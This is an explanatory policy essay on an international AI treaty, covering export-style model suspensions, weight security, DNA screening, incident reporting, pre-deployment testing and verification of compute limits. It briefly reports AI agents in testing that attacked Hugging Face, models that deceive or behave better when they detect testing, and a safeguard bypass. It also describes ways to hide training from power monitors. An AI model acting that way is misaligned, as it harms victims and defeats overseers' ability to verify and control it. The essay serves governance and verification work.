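A government can stop access to an AI model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable had extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone that day. This was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

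The government apparently acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same, and that if officials recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but the government's letter gave no specific details, so nobody could use it to check who was right.

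On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

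Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports security researcher Peter Girnus's point that earlier attempts to limit software exports, such as those on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. The comparison is only partly fair, because encryption programs spread as copies, while Anthropic kept its weights on servers it controlled or contracted for and could turn the model off. Opponents of the encryption controls also printed the code in a book to export it legally.

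An emergency power to suspend a model is therefore practical, at least while the developer keeps the weights. But if a treaty gave governments that power on the June terms, any of them could use it against a rival country's company without explaining why. The treaty would need to require written reasons, equal treatment of models with similar abilities, a time limit and a right of appeal. It should also give other countries a say, since the order cut off users around the world, whose governments had no part in the decision.

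### Stolen and published weights

The control on model weights that the United States rescinded in November applied to legal transfers abroad, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Requiring a licence for those transfers does not stop anyone from stealing the weights. A treaty would do more good if it required developers to protect weights to a standard that rose with the model's measured abilities.

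A simple way to protect model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the data center over the network. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights takes almost 12 days to copy out, which gives the developer time to notice. A service with many customers has to send data faster than that, but text answers are small. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

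Many developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored and train it further. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the June directive would have had almost no effect, because copies would have kept running on other people's computers.

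The directive also provides the best recent argument for open weights. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their software lost access to it in an evening, while a hospital or ministry running a downloaded model could have kept using it. Researchers without a laboratory's budget also depend on open models. A ban on all open release would sacrifice these benefits and confirm the fear in many developing countries that safety rules exist to keep the technology from them.

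Governments could instead require a harder test before developers publish a model. Evaluators would remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous material as an attacker might, and then measure what it can do. Developers would withhold only the models that exceeded a set level of capability. Most open models would pass. But a single capable developer outside the treaty could publish a dangerous model and make it available to everyone.

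### Controls on particular uses

DNA synthesis is the most promising place to control a use of AI. A model can help design a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to make its genetic material, usually by ordering DNA from a specialist company. A treaty could require every supplier to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Manufacturers of laboratory machines that print DNA would have to build in the same checks. The rule would work equally well whether the virus was designed with a closed, stolen or open model.

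Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, which puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that avoid the expense. A treaty requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage. Screening also has to keep improving. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that existing screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught 97% of the versions most likely to work.

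Hacking is much harder to restrict by use. A request to find and fix flaws in a program is ordinary maintenance if the user owns the program and the start of an attack if not, which made the June dispute so hard to settle. Governments could instead restrict access by user. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave Mythos 5 to fewer customers. A treaty could require such staged access for models above a certain score on hacking tests, so that defenders had time to repair their systems. Parties would have to agree on which users to trust, and a bank in Nairobi would want the same early access as one in New York.

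The rule for nuclear command could be one sentence: no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. Bessent's account of this November's talks between Trump and Xi covers military operations in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Governments would give up little by making the promise binding, since none has shown an interest in handing over the decision. But a leader with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of an attack could make a catastrophic mistake while formally in control, so the rule would have to cover warning systems as well as the launch order.

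### Whether to control uses only

Some people would regulate only the use of AI, punishing those who misuse a model and leaving developers free to experiment. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for this approach, since it allows phosgene for making plastics but bans it in weapons. Rules about use would also spare governments from opening their laboratories to rivals, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe preferred limits on behaviour.

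Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks do not begin with a user. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers will probably not be able to detect it, and they may be among the victims. Punishing misuse would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because nobody was using them to do so.

They also argue that rules about use can burden far more people than rules about development. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, covered any AI system with a material effect on someone's access to jobs or services. As they read it, a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. This is a good objection to broad rules about use but a weak one to rules that cover only a few uses, such as DNA orders and nuclear launches. The argument from training is stronger. Controls on use are worth having, especially for biology,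 and may be the only controls left once a model's weights are public, but they don't protect anyone from a model that acts against its own developer.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier AI. They would share reports securely, including reports of near misses, "even if no actual harm has occurred", according to The Independent Singapore. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents. Neither plan yet specifies what must be reported or how soon.

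Wong's model is civil aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. The United States has run a confidential reporting system for this since 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA rather than to the agency that can suspend their licences, and NASA removes their names. The licensing agency generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

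Part of this would transfer to AI. A treaty could require each party to collect reports through a body separate from its prosecutors and to share the technical lessons. Anonymity would be harder to offer because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a company's name would rarely hide its identity. Reports of flaws that attackers could use would also have to stay secret until the affected companies fixed them.

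A binding duty to report could start with severe incidents. Its deadlines could be copied from existing laws such as California's, which requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim. Victims and cloud companies should therefore be able to report incidents too.

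States have agreed on a duty like this very quickly before. The Soviet Union was slow to disclose the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, and that September states adopted a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. It entered into force in October. The convention doesn't limit reactors or give inspectors new powers, which is largely why it was easy to accept.

### Turning "mandatory pre-deployment testing" into a treaty duty

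The September call leaves the details of its testing demand for governments to negotiate, as Hindustan Times pointed out. An invented treaty article might fill the gaps like this:

1. **Covered models.** This article applies to any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to any such model from a developer that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year. Training compute includes every stage of training and the generation of artificial training data. An evaluator may exempt a model that is no more capable than one it has already tested.
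2. **Trigger.** Each party shall forbid developers on its territory to deploy a covered model before an evaluator has tested it. Deployment means publishing the weights, giving outsiders access, or letting the model act on any network connected to the internet. Until then, the developer shall keep the model isolated, including during its own tests.
3. **Evaluator.** A public institute that the treaty organisation has accredited, and that has no financial ties to the developer, shall carry out the test. An institute from another party shall review its methods and findings without access to the model.
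4. **Access.** The developer shall let the evaluator use the model on the developer's premises, with and without safeguards, and train it further. It shall also provide enough computing power and the records of earlier tests and incidents. The evaluator may not copy the weights.
5. **Deadline.** The evaluator shall report within 30 days of receiving full access, and may take another 30 days if it gives written reasons. If it still has not reported, the developer may offer the model from servers it controls but may not publish the weights.
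6. **Consequence of failure.** If a model exceeds a capability threshold in the annex and its safeguards do not reduce the risk to the level set there, the party shall forbid deployment until the model passes a new test. If a developer deploys a model in breach of this article, the party shall order its withdrawal and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Other parties may exclude the model from their markets until the breach ends.

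Suppose a company that spends $4 billion a year on research trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is below the compute threshold, but the company's spending brings it under paragraph 1. Evaluators get full access on 1 March. They find that without its safeguards the model can break into a simulated company network, which exceeds the hacking threshold in the annex. With its safeguards the model refuses, but the evaluators find one narrow way around them. On 31 March they extend the test, and by 30 April the company has fixed the weakness and shown that its monitoring would catch similar attempts. The company may now sell access to the model but may not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

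Most of these choices respond to something that has already gone wrong. Paragraph 2 covers internal use and isolation because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The spending threshold would cover a future model like o1-mini. The written findings would spare a developer an unexplained order like the one Anthropic received. The 30-day period matches the voluntary American review, and the limit on fines comes from the EU's AI Act. The foreign institute reviews the work without access to the model because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators use its most advanced systems.

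These choices also have drawbacks. Thirty days may be enough for hacking tests, but laboratory experiments to test whether a model helps people grow a virus can take months. Evaluators also need good tests before the model arrives, and the British institute spent five months building a single range. A model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. The text as written would cover military models, so governments would probably demand an exemption, and a developer could then move its riskiest work under that exemption. Most seriously, a government that wanted its own company to win could tell its institute to test leniently, and a foreign reviewer who saw only the paperwork might never find out.

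## Verifying compliance

Inspectors under older treaties have long dealt with governments that might cheat. States first declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors then check the declarations and look for anything the states left out. Finally, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy is an honest mistake or a violation.

### How nuclear and chemical inspections work

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors audit each plant much as auditors count the cash in a bank:

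missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material themselves, then seal it or point a camera at it so that they don't have to measure it again on every visit. They aim to notice within a month if anyone diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for a first bomb.

Small measurement errors add up in a large plant. In January 2003 Japan announced that its books for the Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium. That was about 3% of all the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977, and enough for 25 bombs. Officials later explained most of the gap, but for a while the accounts alone could not rule out that someone had taken the plutonium.

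Accounting also misses whatever a state does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. In May 1997 the IAEA's board responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can accept in addition to its existing one. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. In 2003 such samples from a workshop in Tehran contained enriched uranium, although Iran had renovated the building. The protocol is in force in about 140 states. Iran had applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

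Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed that all of them were destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. To deal with undeclared sites, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and that party cannot refuse.

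No party demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Even then, other governments relied on milder procedures. A government that demands an inspection looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and it invites a demand in return. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the treaty organisation choose some sites to inspect at random, so that no government has to accuse another.

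An AI agreement would also need to give inspectors faster access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before it must let inspectors into the site. That is hardly enough time to clean up a nerve gas plant, but a developer could delete the records of a training run in minutes.

The IAEA's dealings with North Korea show how inspectors and governments share the work of judging compliance. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium on one occasion, producing about 90 grams, but laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The inspectors established that the declaration was false without ever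 finding the missing plutonium, and governments had to decide how to respond.

### Six ways to check on AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply a similar sequence to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The owner used the declared chips in the way it claimed.
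2. That use complied with the rules. For example, the model passed the required tests.
3. The owner did not also use the declared chips for something else.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared cluster of chips.

A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat would build one, so the treaty's real detection rate would be about 30%.

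Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points. They judged the readiness of each in 2025.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of what they computed | Flaws in the hardware cannot be repaired after manufacture | Limited versions exist, but a capable state could probably break them |
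| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs engineering and testing |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements show whether the declared work adds up | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Needs research, but could be fitted to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Usable with little preparation |
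| Interviews with staff | Contradictions expose a false story | People can lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects, without the other side's cooperation | Third countries cannot easily check the evidence | In use already |

The verification methods that are ready to use depend on people, and they work better when a secret project needs more people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which makes it harder for a government to silence them.

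Rewards for informants may also help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay them 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would work best against smuggling by companies, because an engineer who exposed a secret government programme would risk far more than losing a job.

The three technical layers could be more precise, but most of the components do not exist yet. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that the great majority of the methods they examined need years of research. They are still hopeful because inspectors who can enter a building, count the chips and question the staff can often do without the missing technology. Governments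 could therefore start sooner if they accepted more intrusive visits, although such visits would also increase the risk of theft.

### Locating the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking advanced chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories make these chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory. Owners would declare the chips already in use, and inspectors would visit to count them, check serial numbers and install cameras to make sure the chips stay in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and leave gaps in monitoring between visits.

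The treaty would have to list the types of chip it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a violator could also use ordinary processors or the graphics chips in gaming computers.

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. If a fraction p of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for k chips chosen at random, their chance of discovering at least one gap is:

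1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who try to locate 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 80, inspectors would have to check about 3,700 for the same chance.

Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

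The United States may soon require something like this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one.

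Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Signals are the hardest to evade, and a Washington research centre found in September that they are also the cheapest. The semiconductor industry's association had told Congress in March that the requirements might be unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

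Nvidia has since weakened the industry's argument. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and newer chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The system already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). However, Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or exactly how it will confirm locations during an audit.

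This is good evidence that a company can track chips on a large scale when their owners cooperate, but weaker evidence that a treaty could rely on such tracking. If a chip stopped reporting, investigators would know something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. China would not let an American company act as inspector, and Nvidia's software does not cover chips made by Chinese companies. A treaty would need a common standard and a neutral body to collect the reports. Inspectors also could not tell from a chip's location what it was computing.

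### Looking for a large training run

Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can calculate the most it could have done. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in training they typically achieve something like 40% of their top speed. For 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 90 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

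At that rate, the cluster would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If a treaty set its threshold there and inspectors confirmed every 90 days that the cluster had started a different job from scratch, the cluster could not have reached the threshold on its own.

Larger clusters need compute accounting. The owner declares every job, inspectors add up the computation those jobs required, and any remaining capacity is unexplained, like the missing plutonium at Tokai. The table shows how much capacity an owner would have to leave unexplained to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, or one of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

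| Cluster and period | Total computation | Share that hides 10^26 FLOP | Share that hides 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Impossible | 3.2% |
| 10,000 chips, 1 year | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 79% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 chips, 1 year | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.9% | 0.08% |

If inspectors could match the accuracy of the Tokai accounts and explain all but 3% of a cluster's yearly output, they could enforce the higher threshold even at the largest of these clusters. They could not enforce the lower threshold there, because the unexplained 3% would be enough for more than 30 forbidden runs.

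The accounts also have to be true. A developer could describe a forbidden run as a permitted one, so inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and see whether they get roughly the same result. Repeating 1% of a 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP run would take 1,000 chips about nine days. If the run had 1,000 stretches between copies and the developer had invented 200 of them, inspectors who repeated ten would have an 89% chance of catching at least one. If it had invented only ten, their chance would be about 10%. Developers might also construct false copies that pass, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such copies among the unsolved problems.

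Inspectors could check for AI training by measuring a data centre's electricity use, without relying on the owner's records. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. This makes the data centre's power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm, which answering users' questions does not. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm in 1% of recordings of permitted work.

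The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most successful, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, hiding also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, a 289-day run would take between a year and a half and almost three years. All the power data came from a computer model, so these findings only justify trying the detection method in a real data centre.

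Tests on real chips have been small. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own readings and got similar accuracy on nine types of chip, but accuracy fell to 43% against one type of disguised training.

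Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach in November. He recorded one chip doing only permitted work and trained software to raise an alarm at anything different, so it did not need examples of every way to cheat. The software detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among permitted work, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

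At that false alarm rate, 10,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off many monitors at once, but the rate is uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm. Kimpson also tested only one small model. An owner serving many different models would have to let inspectors record each kind of work.

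The more serious problem is that the monitor can fail if the original recordings secretly include training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings Kimpson used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run some forbidden training themselves to check that the alarm still works. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

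### Confirming that an evaluation is genuine

A developer could give evaluators a harmless version of a model and sell a different one. The usual defence is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. Evaluators calculate the fingerprint of the model they test, and inspectors later compare it with that of the model customers are using.

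Somebody still has to calculate the second fingerprint on the developer's own machines. Chip makers offer a feature called Confidential Computing, in which the hardware runs only a program that both sides have approved, keeps each side's data encrypted and signs the result. This would hide the weights from the evaluators and the test questions from the developer. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used the feature in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

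The pilot shows that the procedure works between parties who largely trust each other. Rival states would attack the hardware. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD.

Inspectors could also keep a sample of the answers that customers receive and check whether the tested model gives the same ones. This is difficult because tiny differences in the order of calculations can change a model's answer. Developers also update their models often, and each update changes the fingerprint. A treaty would have to specify how large a change requires a new evaluation.

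Even a genuine test result can be worthless if the test is poor. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is so immature that some important properties of a model may be impossible to verify, however secure the procedure.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Chemical inspectors work under "managed access" rules. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps a company's recipes secret. Inspecting AI would be nearly impossible with the computers logged off, but limiting reports to the one fact being checked is a good model.

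Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a developer's work in a data centre secured by both inspectors and the developer's government. The inspectors supply and run the chips, so they know that nobody has tampered with the results. The government controls the building and searches everyone who leaves, so it knows that only an agreed answer gets out, perhaps a single yes or no. Baker and colleagues also mention AI auditors, which could follow up suspicious details as a human would and then have their memories erased. But both sides would first have to trust these auditors, which may be as difficult as the problem the auditors are meant to solve.

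Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would keep a record of everything entering and leaving a data centre without letting inspectors read it:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It rewrites the parts of each message, such as its exact timing, in which the owner could hide a code.
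2. It calculates a fingerprint of each message's content and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The owner gets a copy of everything it sends them, so it can check that no secrets are included.
3. The owner stores the original messages.
4. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random. The owner must produce the matching messages inside a secure facility, where computers check that they fit the declared work.

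If the owner had misreported one message in a thousand, inspectors who checked 3,200 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported message. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. It would make the results of a secret training run hard to get out of the building, but it would not prevent the run. The building would still need guards to stop people from carrying drives out.

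### Where a violation would be hardest to find

How easily inspectors can find a secret training site depends on the compute threshold. A training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 7,900 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 11 megawatts, as much as a small town. Inspectors could look for its power lines, cooling equipment and heat in satellite images. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 80 chips, which fit in ten ordinary servers. These numbers will fall as training becomes more efficient.

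Senator Mike Rounds's office counts at least eight Chinese chip-smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At about $31,000 per chip, $100 million buys some 3,200 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. Chips that disappeared before a treaty began would never appear in its inventory. Chips also keep no trace of the models they trained, whereas nuclear inspectors can find uranium dust years later.

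An owner could also divide a forbidden run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit on outgoing data, like the one that slows the theft of weights. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but have only a slow connection to anything outside the group. At one megabyte per second, each one-terabyte exchange between groups would take almost 12 days instead of about a second.

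Developers are finding ways to train models with fewer exchanges. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with 500 times less communication than usual. With that reduction, a run of 100,000 steps in the example above would still take more than six years. Compressing the data a hundredfold as well would cut the time spent on exchanges to about 23 days. The limit also wouldn't prevent small runs, because one group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP alone in about seven and a half months.

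The difference between training a model and using it is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts the weights towards the better ones. Most of the computation consists of producing answers, which the model also does for customers. Use can be mistaken for training too. When Kimpson tried a program that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained to resist disguises, it labelled every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. A rule that caps training but allows unlimited use would depend on a distinction that inspectors may not be able to measure. Counting all large-scale computation and making owners explain it would remove the need for that distinction, but would require much more reporting.

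### What inspectors could check today

| Duty | Possible to check now? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside evaluators | Yes | The evaluators know whether they got in |
| Screen DNA orders | Yes | Inspectors can place disguised test orders |
| Declare large data centres and their chips | Mostly | Visits, sales records and satellite images, but smuggled chips could escape |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | Victims and employees may come forward, but some incidents are known only to the developer |
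| Stay below 10^26 FLOP at declared sites | Partly | Inspectors need records, visits and interviews, since power monitoring is still experimental |
| Release only the model that evaluators tested | Partly | Fingerprints work if the developer's hardware is honest |
| Stay below 10^24 FLOP everywhere | No | About 80 hidden chips are enough |
| Delete a dangerous model | No | A copy fits on a portable drive |
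| Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | No | No state will open its command system to inspectors |

Test orders are a cheap form of inspection. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers had filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A treaty organisation could repeat such a test every year and publish the results.

A promise that nobody can check may still be worth making if governments have little reason to break it, as with promises about nuclear launch decisions. Governments would be much more tempted to cheat on a cap on AI training, so they will probably need technical methods to verify compliance. They can start testing those methods before they agree on a treaty.

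In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about whether outsiders could measure an explosion accurately enough, and neither ratified it. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. They agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. In an AI version of the experiment, American engineers would hide a training run in a working data centre while Chinese engineers tried to find it, and then they would swap roles.

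## The treaty organisation and its financing

Two willing governments can run a joint experiment with some instruments, but regular inspections also need a permanent organisation to keep records, pay the inspectors and protect them from governments that dislike their findings. States have to agree on who controls that organisation and how it is funded.

### The organs and how they vote

The OPCW, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a useful model for AI because its inspectors visit private companies as well as government sites. All its member states meet every year in a conference that adopts the budget and elects a 41-member Executive Council. The council meets several times a year and handles doubts about compliance. A Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, and 25 independent scientists advise its head.

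| Organ | What it would do under an AI treaty | Voting rule in earlier organisations | Closest existing body for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of parties | Adopt the budget, elect the council, change thresholds | OPCW: consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | UN Global Dialogue, which takes no decisions |
| Council | Judge compliance, accredit evaluators | OPCW: two-thirds of all members. IAEA: a majority of those voting, or two-thirds on the budget | None |
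| Technical secretariat | Run the organisation, draft standards | No vote; its head decides | A UN office that supports the scientific panel |
| Scientific body | Advise on risks and thresholds | Usually consensus | UN scientific panel |
| Inspectorate | Establish facts | No vote | National testing institutes, which have no treaty powers |

The voting rule can decide the outcome of a case. In June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The motion passed because abstentions do not count under the board's rule. Under the OPCW council's rule, it would have needed 24 votes and failed.

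It also matters whether the council must vote to approve an inspection or to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. If the council had to approve each inspection instead, a suspected state would need far fewer allies on the council to block one.

States with the most advanced technology usually want guaranteed seats on the governing board. The IAEA's outgoing board gives 13 seats to the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, chosen partly by region, and the full membership elects the other 22. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 11 of those 22 came up for election in 2025. An AI council could similarly reserve seats for the states that host the most computing power. The United States and China would then always have seats, but neither could veto findings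 about itself.

Governments can set up much of a treaty organisation before the treaty enters into force. Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention created a preparatory commission in 1993, which trained inspectors during the four years before the convention took effect. The commission for the nuclear test ban runs about 300 monitoring stations, at a cost of more than $100 million a year, though the treaty is still not in force. An AI commission could accredit evaluators and try out monitoring equipment while legislatures debated ratification.

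### What already exists

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to serve in a personal capacity. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The panel publishes its findings without UN approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

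The panel's independence allows it to work quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the panel published a brief on it on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

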